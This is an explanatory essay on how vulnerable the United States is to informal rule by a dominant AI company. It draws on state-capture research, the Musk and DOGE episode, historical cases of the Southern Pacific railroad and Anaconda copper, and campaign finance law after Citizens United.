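# How vulnerable the United States is to informal rule by a dominant AI company

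## What informal rule by a company means

Informal rule by a company means that one company controls the government decisions that matter to it, durably and across the branches of government. This happens without a coup, and elections, courts and public offices formally continue. Political scientists have studied milder and harsher versions of this, mostly in post-communist Europe, Latin America and Africa. The question now arises for the United States too, because a few artificial intelligence (AI) companies have become very rich very quickly, spend money on elections, and sell models that government offices use.

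A company seeking informal rule would face a government whose powers are divided. Congress makes federal law and controls spending, and a bill must pass both of its chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. The president can veto bills, runs the federal agencies, and nominates their heads and federal judges, whom the Senate confirms or rejects. Federal judges serve for life and can strike down laws. Each of the fifty states has its own governor, legislature, courts and laws. Voters choose a president every four years, and in the midterm elections halfway through that term they choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate. In the November 2026 midterms, the Democrats took both chambers from President Donald Trump's Republican Party and flipped seven Senate seats, as Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*.

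A dominant AI company would be so far ahead that government and business had no adequate substitute for its models. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build models. None of these companies is dominant, because a customer who loses access to one of the three leaders' models can switch to another's.

### From a single favour to rule

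Influence over government comes in degrees, and people often offer evidence of a low degree as proof of the highest.

The lowest degree of company influence is an ordinary lobbying win. In 2025 Trump imposed sweeping tariffs, which business leaders had neither chosen nor prevented, and then abruptly backed off. Jerry Davis, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, recounts in IMD's *Welcome to the Gilded Cage* (2025) that business leaders lobbied, some of them openly, and won a haphazard set of exemptions. The larger retreat was probably a response to the bond market, which Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett cited and where a sell-off threatened to raise the government's borrowing costs.

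One step up is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The American example is less clear. Companies belonging to Elon Musk, the world's richest man, faced dozens of federal investigations and legal cases from the Biden years. By June 2025 the government had dropped many of them, and in more than 40 other matters regulators had taken no public action for several months or more, according to NBC News reporting that Davis quotes. Musk had meanwhile led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that made deep cuts to many of the agencies overseeing his businesses. This may be capture, but investigations also stall for ordinary reasons, and the regulators may have been following the president's wishes more than Musk's.

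Capture of a whole policy area covers the law, the agencies that apply it and the politicians who might change it. Cryptocurrency is the nearest recent American case, though the capture would be by an industry rather than one firm. *Is state capture coming to the United States?*, by Zenobia Ismail, says the crypto industry reportedly spent $130 million on the 2024 election and put $40 million into unseating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, though it is unclear whether the money decided the race. The industry, which openly wanted deregulation, boasted of the most crypto-friendly Congress in history, and Trump had said he would make the country the crypto capital of the world. The industry's success in 2024 did not give crypto firms a say over immigration or defence, and Brown won a Senate seat again in November 2026, beating the Republican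 Jon Husted.

No American company has reached the top of the scale, rule across branches. Musk came closest, but his power ran through the executive branch alone, so even at its height it fell short of informal rule. His political action committee had spent more than $200 million on Trump's 2024 campaign, according to PolitiFact, and in early 2025 he held sway over staffing, budgets and computer systems across the federal agencies while Tesla and SpaceX kept their government contracts. *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?*, a fall 2025 essay in American Affairs, recounts that DOGE claimed savings of $180 billion against an original goal of $2 trillion, and that after roughly five months Musk was out and feuding publicly with the president. The essay credits Congress, the press, civil society groups and a great many lawsuits for this outcome. That gives the institutions somewhat too much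 credit, because Musk's position depended on the president and he quarrelled with him, which a more careful businessman might have avoided.

### Lobbying, regulatory capture and state capture

Elizabeth Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, defines state capture as systematic corruption in which narrow interest groups take control of the institutions that make public policy and use them for their own ends. The idea grew out of regulatory capture, for which she uses Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's standard definition of regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action.

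State capture differs from regulatory capture mainly in scope. If an AI company persuaded a safety regulator to go easy on its models year after year, that would be regulatory capture. If it got Congress to rewrite the campaign finance laws in its favour, chose the officials who audit government contracts and decided which firms received public money, it would have captured core functions of the state. Those functions include appointments, the distribution of public assets and the rules for the press and civic groups.

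Lobbying can be proper. Legislators cannot foresee every effect of a bill, and the people it would hurt ought to be able to tell them. In Dávid-Barrett's account, lobbying starts to look corrupt when it relies more on money than on evidence, or when it happens in private. Ismail adds that lobbyists have traditionally tried to influence officials already in office, rather than election results. In the United States, super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) have blurred that distinction by letting donors who lobby officials also try to influence elections.

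Informal rule overlaps with state capture but differs from it in two ways. State capture in Dávid-Barrett's sense is a kind of corruption, so it requires improper influence. A company could in principle come to rule by lawful means alone, through legal campaign spending, legal hiring of former officials, and a government that cannot do without its product. State capture also leaves open who leads. Ismail (2025) describes the current understanding of it as close collusion between the executive and a narrow group of outside elites, usually wealthy businesspeople. The politician may well be the senior partner in such an arrangement, but under informal rule the company is.

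The economist George Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this because policies often have unintended winners. They want evidence of how influence was exerted and that it produced the result. By that standard, an AI policy that pleases an AI company does not show capture, because the president may have favoured it for his own reasons.

### How captors work

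Dávid-Barrett sorts the mechanisms into three groups, which she calls pillars.

Captors shape the rules by targeting elections, the constitution, the legislature, the security forces and the economic sectors on which everything else depends. Laws stay in force for a long time, so an advantage that a captor writes into one lasts after the people who passed it have left office. The targeting of strategic sectors is most relevant to AI. Whoever controls a sector as critical as banking or power supply can set terms for the rest of the economy, and a dominant AI company might hold a comparable position.

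Captors also steer administration through budgets, appointments and contracts. Contracts can give them influence over a lot of money, since government purchasing makes up about 30% of public spending on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Dávid-Barrett notes that where patronage works well, officials anticipate what their patron wants and act on it, which leaves investigators little evidence to find.

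Captors also disable those who hold power to account: courts, prosecutors, public auditors, journalists, civic groups and universities. They can do it quietly, by cutting an auditor's budget or changing how judges get their cases. She finds that in the few countries that stopped a capture midway, people in the judicial branch played a critical part.

Just after the 2024 election, Ismail judged that the first two mechanisms were already operating in the United States. Her evidence was mostly that billionaires and industries spent money on campaigns and owned media, which is much looser than what Dávid-Barrett describes. The third mechanism has since become easier to document. Just Security's *Is the U.S. Becoming a Captured State?* lists sidelined inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies) and a Justice Department anti-corruption section that reportedly shrank from 30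 attorneys to five. But the article attributes this to the president and says his family, friends and allies gain from it, so it is not evidence that a company disabled any of these checks.

### Four tests

To count as informal rule, a company's influence would have to pass four tests:

1. The company gets its way against opposition. If it asks only for what the president already wanted, nobody can tell who is in charge.
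2. It gets its way on matters beyond its own regulation, such as taxes, trade, war or the choice of judges.
3. Its hold lasts longer than one administration, and so survives a change of president.
4. The usual correctives fail. Elections, courts, the press and rival companies do not undo what it has won.

The crypto industry arguably passes the first test, since Brown was a real opponent and lost, but it does not pass the second. Musk clearly passes the second and perhaps passed the first for a few months, but he falls years short of the third.

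The first test can miss the strongest influence, because officials who anticipate a company's wishes rarely come into open conflict with it. The sociologist Fred Block made a related argument in 1977, which Davis summarises: governments need economic growth and growth needs business confidence, so politicians look after business without taking orders from anyone. By the start of Trump's second term, seven technology companies made up a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms. A president who watches the stock market has reason to keep such companies happy whether or not they ask. A lack of open conflict is therefore weak evidence either way, and the most useful cases are those in which a company and the government openly wanted different things.

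### What to call the present system

Scholars disagree about what the American system has already become. The dispute matters here because the rival labels put different people in charge.

One camp believes that business, or the very rich, dominates government. President Joe Biden warned in his farewell address of January 2025 that an oligarchy was forming. Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, treats concentrated wealth and power as an internal threat to constitutional democracy. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, argue that technology billionaires hold unprecedented influence over states, partly through their cloud computing and satellite systems. The journalist Peter Geoghegan went further in May 2025, weeks before Musk broke with Trump. Introducing an interview with Dávid-Barrett in Democracy for Sale's *This is what Elon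 wanted*, he called the American government Musk's "personal fiefdom" and described what was happening as state capture.

This camp has older and stronger evidence in a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined hundreds of policy outcomes and concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens had little or none. But they studied the wealthy and organised business in general, and businesses want different things. Davis points out, for example, that steelmakers favour tariffs that carmakers oppose. To rule, one company would have to get its way against other rich companies too.

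In Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's account, the ruler is in charge and companies are mainly targets. In 2002 they coined the term competitive authoritarianism for countries where elections are real but the people in power abuse the state to tilt them. Levitsky and Way (2026), in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, conclude that the United States became such a country in Trump's second term. They find it comparable to Hungary under Viktor Orbán on the eleven criteria they had earlier used to score 35 regimes, though they doubt the new regime will last. One of the abuses they list is "coerced corporate money". Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026), in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, describe wealthy donors, including Reid Hoffman, one of the Democrats' largest, pulling back for fear of investigation. Hartwell and Olsen (2026), in *The Disposable Oligarchs*, draw a parallel with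 Russia, where the tycoons of the 1990s gained great power over one president and then became targets of the next.

Others think both labels go too far. The American Affairs essay argues that the United States is still a democracy. It finds "state capture" the more useful of the two ideas, but sees no conclusive evidence that systematic capture has happened. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates the world's political systems, takes a middle position. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) drops the country from the liberal democracies for the first time in over 50 years but still classes it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* explains.

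The midterms did not settle the argument over Way's label. Days before the vote, he said in The New Republic's *Transcript* (2026) that it would still apply after a Democratic wave. He and Levitsky point out that oppositions sometimes win unfair elections, so the label is hard to refute by counting seats. Still, the result is strong evidence against any claim that someone, whether a president or a company, already controls the outcome of American elections.

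Since 2025, rich companies that clashed with the president have mostly given way, which supports Levitsky and Way on this narrower point. Musk lost his place. In a talk reported by the Harvard Kennedy School, Levitsky named Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the media company Paramount among those who backed down before the president. In mid-2025 Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta still faced federal antitrust action, although technology executives had spent millions on the inauguration and sat near the front. But none of these companies was a dominant AI company, and a president can more easily bully a firm that the government could replace. The watchdog offices that the administration has emptied would also be unavailable to investigate a company.

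## How companies have captured governments abroad and in American states

The most systematic measurements of state capture come from countries that had recently left communism. In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed nearly 4,000 firms in 22 of these countries, from the Czech Republic to Uzbekistan. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) used the answers in *Seize the state, seize the day* to estimate how far firms were shaping the law for their own benefit and what they gained by it.

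The researchers distinguished capture, in which a firm pays a legislator or minister to change a rule, from everyday bribery, such as paying an inspector to overlook one. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later statement to South Africa's inquiry into state capture, describes how capture was measured. Managers reported whether private payments to people in parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties had directly and significantly affected their business. The more managers who said yes, the higher the country's level of capture. Firms that had made such payments themselves counted as captors.

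In the high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to report that their property rights had become more secure. Other firms seem to have suffered as a result, because business as a whole in these countries grew at somewhat less than half the rate in low-capture countries. Some of the captors' lead may exist because fast-growing firms have more money for bribes. But captors in low-capture countries had few advantages over other firms there, so how much captors gained evidently depended on the kind of state they were bribing.

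At any given pace of economic reform, capture was much lower where civil liberties were stronger, and countries that changed governments more often made more progress towards a market economy. On both counts, the United States seems hard to capture. Control of the White House changed parties in each of the last three presidential elections, and the opposition has just won Congress. Levitsky and Way would say, however, that civil liberties are weaker than they were.

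A more basic reason the survey transfers poorly to the United States is that the post-communist states were handing out the property of a whole economy while they wrote the laws to govern it, so one corrupt decision could give a firm control of both an industry and its rules. The United States settled most of its property law long ago, and thousands of established firms would fight a change that favoured one of them. AI is a partial exception, because much of the law on it is still unwritten and a company that shapes the first laws may keep the advantage for years.

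The survey also counted illicit payments, but most American companies seek influence in other ways. Kaufmann tried to account for this with a 2004 World Economic Forum survey of executives in 104 countries. Executives reported little capture in Scandinavia and far more in the United States, Brazil and much of the former Soviet Union. Rich countries in general had little bribery but a good deal of capture once he included its quasi-legal forms. These are executives' opinions from more than twenty years ago about business influence in general, so they are not evidence about rule by one firm. But they are decent evidence that wealth and old institutions do not protect a country from capture.

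### Oligarchs and rulers

In South Africa under President Jacob Zuma, who governed from 2009 to 2018, a business family got as far as choosing ministers. Just Security recounts the findings of the official inquiry. The Guptas, who had interests in mining, energy, transport and media contracts, got the minerals minister they wanted after his predecessor lost the job for refusing to cooperate with them. Zuma's government also replaced the heads of all three intelligence agencies. More than 2,000 experienced staff left the tax service, and the number of prosecutors fell by 22%. Estimates of the country's losses run from $3 billion to $17 billion.

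Yet the Guptas' great influence over Zuma gave them power only while he was president, and they had no means of keeping it under his successor. Zuma's party forced him to resign in 2018, the inquiry held more than 400 televised hearings, and the family fled to the United Arab Emirates.

The American parallel in Just Security's comparison is the damage to watchdogs. About a quarter of the investigations staff at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, and almost a third of its auditors have left or lost their jobs. The parallel is much weaker on who benefits. In the article's other examples of personal rule, El Salvador under Nayib Bukele and Sri Lanka under the Rajapaksa family, the captors were the rulers themselves, and its American examples mostly concern the president's own circle.

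Guatemala is the more worrying precedent for capture by a company, because the people who captured its government did not need a particular president in office. A loose alliance of officials, private elites, soldiers and organised criminals had filled the courts and the prosecution service with its people. Bernardo Arévalo won the presidency in 2023 on a promise to fight corruption, but he could not remove the attorney general or the judges who were obstructing him. An American company that helped to choose federal judges would have a similar advantage, because those judges serve for life.

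Russia shows how quickly a government can regain power over the businesses that captured it. Hellman and Kaufmann had concluded that such businesses often held more power than politicians, and Russia in the 1990s was the best-known example. Their *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* opens with Vladimir Putin, then the new president, telling Russia's business leaders in July 2000 that "you have yourselves formed this very state". The remark sounded like a concession. Three years later the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, and most of his oil company eventually came under state ownership.

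The tycoons had bought influence over a government that still controlled the police and prosecutors and could reopen the deals that had made them rich. An American president has some of the same powers, and Trump threatened Musk's government contracts when the two fell out in June 2025, days after Musk had left government. But American courts make it much harder to jail an owner and seize his company. That protection would help a company resist a president, and it would also help a company that had captured part of the government keep its control.

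Hellman and Kaufmann note that capture through political money is also common below the national level, where wealth is often concentrated and politics less competitive. The two American cases closest to company rule were both at the state level.

### The Southern Pacific in California

When a competitor absorbed the Southern Pacific Railroad, the Los Angeles Times (1996) wrote that the railroad had once owned governors, entire legislatures and political parties. The economist Stuart Daggett's *Chapters on the History of the Southern Pacific* (1922) gives a more careful account, based on court records, company reports and the owners' private letters.

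The owners were Sacramento merchants, chiefly Leland Stanford and Collis Huntington. They built the western part of the first transcontinental railway, which opened in 1869, and came to control most of California's railways. Farmers and merchants away from the coast and rivers had no other practical way to move their goods, and the company charged them higher rates than it charged shippers who had an alternative.

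The transcontinental railroads also paid to make shippers' alternatives worse. Between 1871 and 1886 they guaranteed the Pacific Mail Steamship Company more than $11 million in earnings, and in return they set its prices for freight between New York and San Francisco. The steamers earned only a little over half of that sum, and the railroads made up the rest. Trade between the two cities by way of Panama fell from $70 million in 1869 to $2.3 million in 1884. Gold shipments and passengers would have moved to the railway anyway, but Daggett attributes a considerable share of the decline to these agreements.

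The company turned this dependence into political power. Legislators from districts without a railway knew that a hostile vote might delay the track. Friendly merchants could hope for better rates, and lawmakers and judges travelled on free passes. Huntington himself complained in 1890 that a man who wanted to be a constable thought he first needed the railroad's permission. Daggett believes that the company did buy some votes, but fewer than people thought. It had so many other favours to give that it usually didn't need bribes, which are hard to hide.

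Its clearest success was over its own regulator. A new state constitution had created an elected commission of three with power to set railroad rates, which began work in 1880:

- George Stoneman wanted large cuts and usually lost by two votes to one.
- Cone, a wealthy farmer, took the draft rates to the railroad's general manager for comment and then agreed not to press the cut in passenger fares. While in office he bought a ranch and resold it within months to the Southern Pacific's treasurer, at a profit of about $100,000.
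- Beerstecher, who had little money when he took office, became at least $12,000 richer on a salary of $4,000 a year. A committee of the state legislature concluded that only bribery could explain his conduct.

In two years and seven months the commission secured only some cuts on farm products, which Cone had settled with the company. The case meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, since the means of influence and the result are both on record. But the company did not control the whole state. The legislature exposed the two commissioners, and in 1882 Californians elected Stoneman governor.

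The company was also less competent than its reputation suggested. The historian Richard White found quarrelling owners and bumbling agents in Huntington's correspondence, as he recounts in *Richard White on Frank Norris, The Octopus, and the Southern Pacific Railroad*. In 1890 Huntington replaced Stanford as president of the company and all but accused Stanford of using its money to win a seat in the US Senate.

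The railroad had a harder time getting its way in Washington than in Sacramento. Huntington spent four days a week there when Congress was sitting, and he sometimes got the committee members he wanted. But he could not stop the Thurman Act of 1878, which made the company put money aside to repay its federal loans. He faced Thomas Scott, a railroad man lobbying for a competing southern line, and many members whose voters did not depend on the Southern Pacific. In 1875 Huntington had guessed that in Arizona, then a thinly settled territory, $5,000 would be enough to get the legislature called together and a charter granted free of taxes and rate control. Even there, the legislation he wanted did not pass until 1887.

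The Southern Pacific railroad's hold on California weakened before voters ended it. Reform Republicans formed the Lincoln-Roosevelt League, and History News Network credits them with a system of party primaries, which let voters rather than party managers choose candidates. In the 1908 primary the League and the party organisation each won 33 legislative nominations, according to a partisan newspaper of the time in the YoreAnaheim archive. Two years later the League's candidate, Hiram Johnson, won the governorship after a campaign almost entirely about the railroad.

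Johnson's money and support came largely from other businesses. Fox and Hounds Daily's *After 100 Years, It’s Time To Stop Bashing The Railroad* (2011) lists oil, farming, groceries, banking, real estate and manufacturing among his backers, all of them unhappy customers of the railroad. The railroad's influence was already fading by then, and every Republican in the primary was attacking it. The railroad had been powerful because other California businesses depended on it, but that dependence also gave them a reason to fund its defeat.

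### Anaconda in Montana

Montana was much smaller. Only about 52,000 men voted there in 1894, and copper dominated its economy. Mine owners had shaped the state from the start. Under the 1889 constitution they paid tax on the original price of a claim, often $5, and on net proceeds that they calculated themselves. State legislatures chose US senators at the time, and in 1899 the mine owner William Clark spent about $1 million bribing Montana's legislators to elect him. He resigned after a Senate investigation found against him, but the legislature elected him again in 1901.

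By then executives of Standard Oil, the dominant American oil company, had bought the Anaconda mining company and placed it under a new parent, Amalgamated Copper. Their main obstacle was Augustus Heinze, a smaller mine owner who had spent heavily to elect two judges in the mining city of Butte. Heinze's crews dug into Amalgamated's ore, and when the company sued, the judges sided with him.

Amalgamated wanted a law that would let it take its cases to other judges. Jacobsen (1987), in *The Battle for Direct Legislation*, shows that the legislature had already passed one such measure in 1901, which Governor Joseph Toole vetoed, and another in early 1903, which the state supreme court struck down. In October 1903 one of Heinze's judges awarded him a valuable mine and in effect declared Amalgamated an illegal trust.

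The company then closed its mines, smelters, mills, railway and logging camps across Montana. According to the Montana Historical Society's textbook, 15,000 people were out of work with winter coming, and almost every business in the state suffered. Amalgamated kept only its newspapers running, and they blamed Heinze. He won over an angry crowd of 10,000 at the Butte courthouse, but he could not give them their jobs back. The company offered to reopen if Toole called a special session of the legislature to pass the law it wanted. The miners' union joined the calls for a session, Toole gave in, and the legislators passed the law in December.

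The textbook says work resumed the day after the law passed, but the Verdigris Project's *Butte, America's Story Episode 33* says the company was so confident that it reopened before the legislators met. The second account is more likely, because an Idaho newspaper quoted in the textbook wrote that Amalgamated had forced the state to submit in just three weeks.

Amalgamated's shutdown is the clearest American example of a company using a state's dependence on it to command the legislature. It is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had already passed similar measures twice and Heinze did control the judges. The shutdown shows that Amalgamated could decide when the legislature met and what it voted on, but not that the company could have got any law it wanted.

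Heinze sold out in 1906, but other Montanans did not give up. In the 1904 campaign both main parties endorsed the initiative and referendum, which let citizens propose laws and vote on laws the legislature has passed. Of the seven state senators up for re-election who had opposed the idea in 1903, only one kept his seat. The legislature approved an amendment establishing both measures in 1905, and Montanans used the initiative 32 times between 1908 and 1924, including to limit corporate political spending.

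Amalgamated's Montana businesses became the Anaconda Copper Mining Company in 1915. From 1912, a miner in Butte needed a company card to look for work, and lost it if he spoke against the company. *From the Sixth Floor to the Copper Dome* (Snow, 2003) examines how much political power Anaconda had between 1920 and 1959. The company kept every workers' compensation initiative off the general election ballot. By the usual account, only one governor elected in nearly a century was not the company's choice.

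Snow still rejects the idea that Anaconda ruled Montana in those years, though he thinks it may have done so for short periods before 1920. The best evidence against the idea is the 1924 election. Governor Joseph Dixon wanted to tax the mines properly, and Anaconda spent heavily to defeat him. He lost, but on the same day voters passed the mine tax by initiative. Farmers and ranchers in eastern Montana, who did not depend on copper for their living, voted for it overwhelmingly.

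Newspapers were one of Anaconda's main political tools. It bought them when it faced a serious opponent and sold them when the threat passed. In the late 1910s it also began lending to indebted papers, which gave it influence without ownership. After the 1924 defeat it took control of eight dailies with 55–60% of the state's newspaper market. The papers' earlier attacks on opponents had annoyed readers, so the papers now mostly ignored opponents and news that was bad for the company.

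In 1959 Anaconda sold its last seven daily papers to Lee Enterprises, a newspaper chain. Time reported that Anaconda had found the papers did it more harm than good. In a recollection published by the Montana Historical Society, a former employee says that after the sale, critical stories about Anaconda reached the front page and the company's friends could no longer phone headquarters to keep their names out of the paper.

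California's voters removed the company that dominated their state, but no single defeat ended Anaconda's hold on Montana. Anaconda had bought huge mines in Chile in the 1920s, Butte's copper was becoming expensive to dig, and by the 1950s the company was losing interest in the state. Its former junior partner, the Montana Power Company, took over much of its political role.

Anaconda never had comparable power in Washington. It told Montanans in 1924 that it supported about a fifth of the state's population, but it supported only a tiny share of the country's. Montanans kept electing the company's opponents to Congress, including Mike Mansfield and James Murray. When federal law strengthened unions in the 1930s, Anaconda had to recognise its workers' unions for the first time since 1918.

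### Conditions for capture

Five conditions helped these companies, and they hold to very different degrees in the United States today:

- One dominant employer or supplier. Amalgamated could stop Montana's economy within days. No AI company can do that to the United States while customers can switch between leading models, but this could change faster than the other conditions.
- Few veto points, meaning offices or bodies whose agreement is needed before policy can change. Amalgamated needed one governor and one small legislature. The federal government has many more veto points, which makes it hard for a company to get a new law. They also make it easier to block one, and blocking was most of what Anaconda wanted.
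- Weak limits on political money. This holds strongly, since super PACs may spend without limit.
- Owned media. No AI company owns anything like Anaconda's share of the press, although Google and Meta run platforms through which many Americans find their news.
- No rival of equal weight. This does not hold at present. AI companies have powerful competitors, and their customers include most of American business, which could turn against a supplier as California's shippers did.

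## Election spending after Citizens United

An American company may not give money directly to a candidate for Congress, but it may spend as much as it likes to get one elected or defeated, as long as it does not coordinate the spending with a candidate. This combination of rules comes from how judges have interpreted the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to limit freedom of speech.

### How unlimited spending became legal

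After the Watergate scandal, Congress limited both what donors could give to candidates and what anyone could spend on campaigns. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on giving but struck down the limits on spending. It reasoned that a large gift to a candidate can be made in exchange for political favors, but that people who pay for their own advertisements are exercising free speech. It also held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively greater say. This rules out the most obvious argument for limiting a very rich company's spending, that it can outspend everyone else.

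A separate ban on corporate election spending lasted until *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, which the Court decided five to four in January 2010. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton. The majority held that corporations and unions may make independent expenditures, which is spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any campaign. It reasoned that such spending does not corrupt because the candidate has not arranged it. The ruling left in place the ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates, which dates from 1907.

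Two months after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court extended its reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts to groups that only spend independently cannot corrupt either, and they struck down the $5,000 annual limit on such gifts. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to restore the limit, so the justices have never ruled directly on the decision that made super PACs possible.

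Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. The tax code lets "social welfare" organisations spend on elections, or give to super PACs, as long as politics is not their main activity. Money that reaches elections through groups like these is called dark money.

The Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy used such a nonprofit to get a law passed. It put about $60 million into a group that Larry Householder, a state legislator, secretly controlled. Householder spent part of the money electing allies, who then made him speaker of the Ohio House. In 2019 he pushed through a bailout of more than $1 billion for two nuclear plants. No other recent American case comes as close to one company buying the leadership of a legislature. But federal investigators uncovered the scheme, legislators repealed the bailout, and a jury convicted Householder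 of racketeering in 2023.

The ban on coordination is supposed to keep super PACs separate from the candidates they support. If a group spends money in consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's request, the law treats the spending as a contribution. In practice campaigns have several legal ways around this:

- A campaign can post the messages it wants on its public website, along with the voters it wants to reach, and a super PAC can read them there.
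- A candidate can be the featured speaker at a super PAC's fundraising event.
- Former aides can run the super PAC that supports their old boss.
- Since March 2024, when the Federal Election Commission (FEC) issued an advisory opinion on the subject, groups have been able to plan door-to-door canvassing together with a campaign. Musk's committee did this for Trump that year.

A company with federal contracts may not give to a federal super PAC, a restriction that matters particularly to AI companies. The company's founders, employees and investors may still give, so personal fortunes are at least as important as company treasuries.

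### Party money and an absent regulator

In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* to strike down the limits on what a political party could spend in coordination with its candidates. Those limits had ranged from $65,300 for most House races to about $32 million for the presidential race.

Justice Elena Kagan explained in her dissent how a donor could use the change. A donor may give a candidate only $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined. But the donor can also give up to half a million dollars through a joint fund that divides the money among the candidate's campaign and the national and state parties. The party can now use its share to pay the candidate's bills. Parties had already paid candidates' bills within the old limits. In one example from the case, a campaign made an advertisement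 by itself and sent the invoice to the party, which replied that it would process it.

The decision left the coordination ban on super PACs and other outside groups in place, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) stressed. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect parties to become more attractive to donors. A company cannot take much advantage of this itself, because corporations may not give to a party's campaign funds, but its shareholders can. A hundred rich employees giving $500,000 each would supply $50 million.

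The Court's definition of corruption matters more for informal rule than the new party rules do. The majority accepted limits on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for an official act, or the appearance of such an exchange. Influence, access and an official's gratitude do not count as corruption, however large the sums. A company could therefore gain a great deal of power over Congress without doing anything that campaign finance law is allowed to forbid.

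The majority trusted the remaining rules to prevent abuse, namely those on disclosure and on gifts that donors direct to a particular candidate. It regarded weak enforcement as a problem for the executive branch to fix. But at the time there was almost no civil enforcement. According to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026), the FEC needs four commissioners to approve an enforcement action and has only two. It has been unable to meet for more than a year and a half. More than 300 cases are waiting, and nearly a third are close to the five-year deadline for bringing them.

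On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee sent two Republican nominees for the Federal Election Commission to the full Senate, which will probably confirm them before Democrats take control of the chamber in January. The commission could then act again, with two Republicans and two Democrats, but any one of them could block a case because pursuing it takes four votes. The Justice Department can still prosecute deliberate violations, though it answers to a president who may have benefited from them.

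### What the money buys

Researchers have found it hard to show that campaign spending changes many votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign mailed, called or visited a random selection of voters, and the researchers compared those voters' choices with everyone else's. Their best estimate was that contact had zero effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Contact months before the vote did change some minds, but the effect faded by election day. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

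Most of these experiments did not test television, where super PACs spend much of their money. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022), found that advertising shifts votes, and shifts more of them in races for lower office than in presidential races. A plausible reason is that most people already have a view of the presidential candidates.

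Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams (2016) studied elections to state legislatures in *The Business of American Democracy*. About half the states had banned corporate or union election spending before *Citizens United* ended those bans in 2010, and the other states served as a comparison. Republican candidates' chances of winning a state house seat rose by about four percentage points more in the states that lost their bans, and by ten or more in several of them. The comparison accounts for the national swing to the Republicans in 2010, but the two groups of states may have been diverging anyway. The result is consistent with research on advertising. A company's money probably has the most effect in primaries and state races that few people follow, and it can have very little effect on who becomes president.

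Political donations also make it easier to meet with officials, and the evidence for this is unusually strong. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the rest that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when told the attendees were donors. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes. These were ordinary donors, and a company that had just spent millions on a race would probably get meetings even more easily.

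Whether money buys policy is much more disputed. The study by Gilens and Page compared what the government did with what Americans at different incomes wanted on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. Its critics argue that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

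Gilens and Page answered that simple majorities don't show how strongly each group feels, and that the gap widens when the two groups differ sharply. Even if they are right, the study is weak evidence about a single company. Pollsters ask about taxes and wars but seldom about the liability clause in a technology bill, where a company would be most likely to get what it wanted unnoticed.

### The unspent fund

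A super PAC can influence a legislator without spending anything, if the legislator fears what it could spend. Suppose a super PAC has $200 million and lets fifty members of Congress know that it could spend $10 million on advertising against each one who votes the wrong way. Carrying out every threat would cost $500 million, but if forty-five members comply, it needs only $50 million to punish the other five. Twenty members acting together would exhaust its money, which is one reason party leaders could protect their members if they chose to.

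In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan present a formal model in which an interest group gets a politician's cooperation partly by threatening to fund the opponent. In the model, the contributions that researchers can see are therefore a small part of the money that influences the politician.

AI donors have since copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. In early 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost her primary. That autumn it campaigned against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Its advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, because the aim was to defeat the candidate and so warn other politicians against opposing the industry. Fairshake entered 2026 with more than $190 million.

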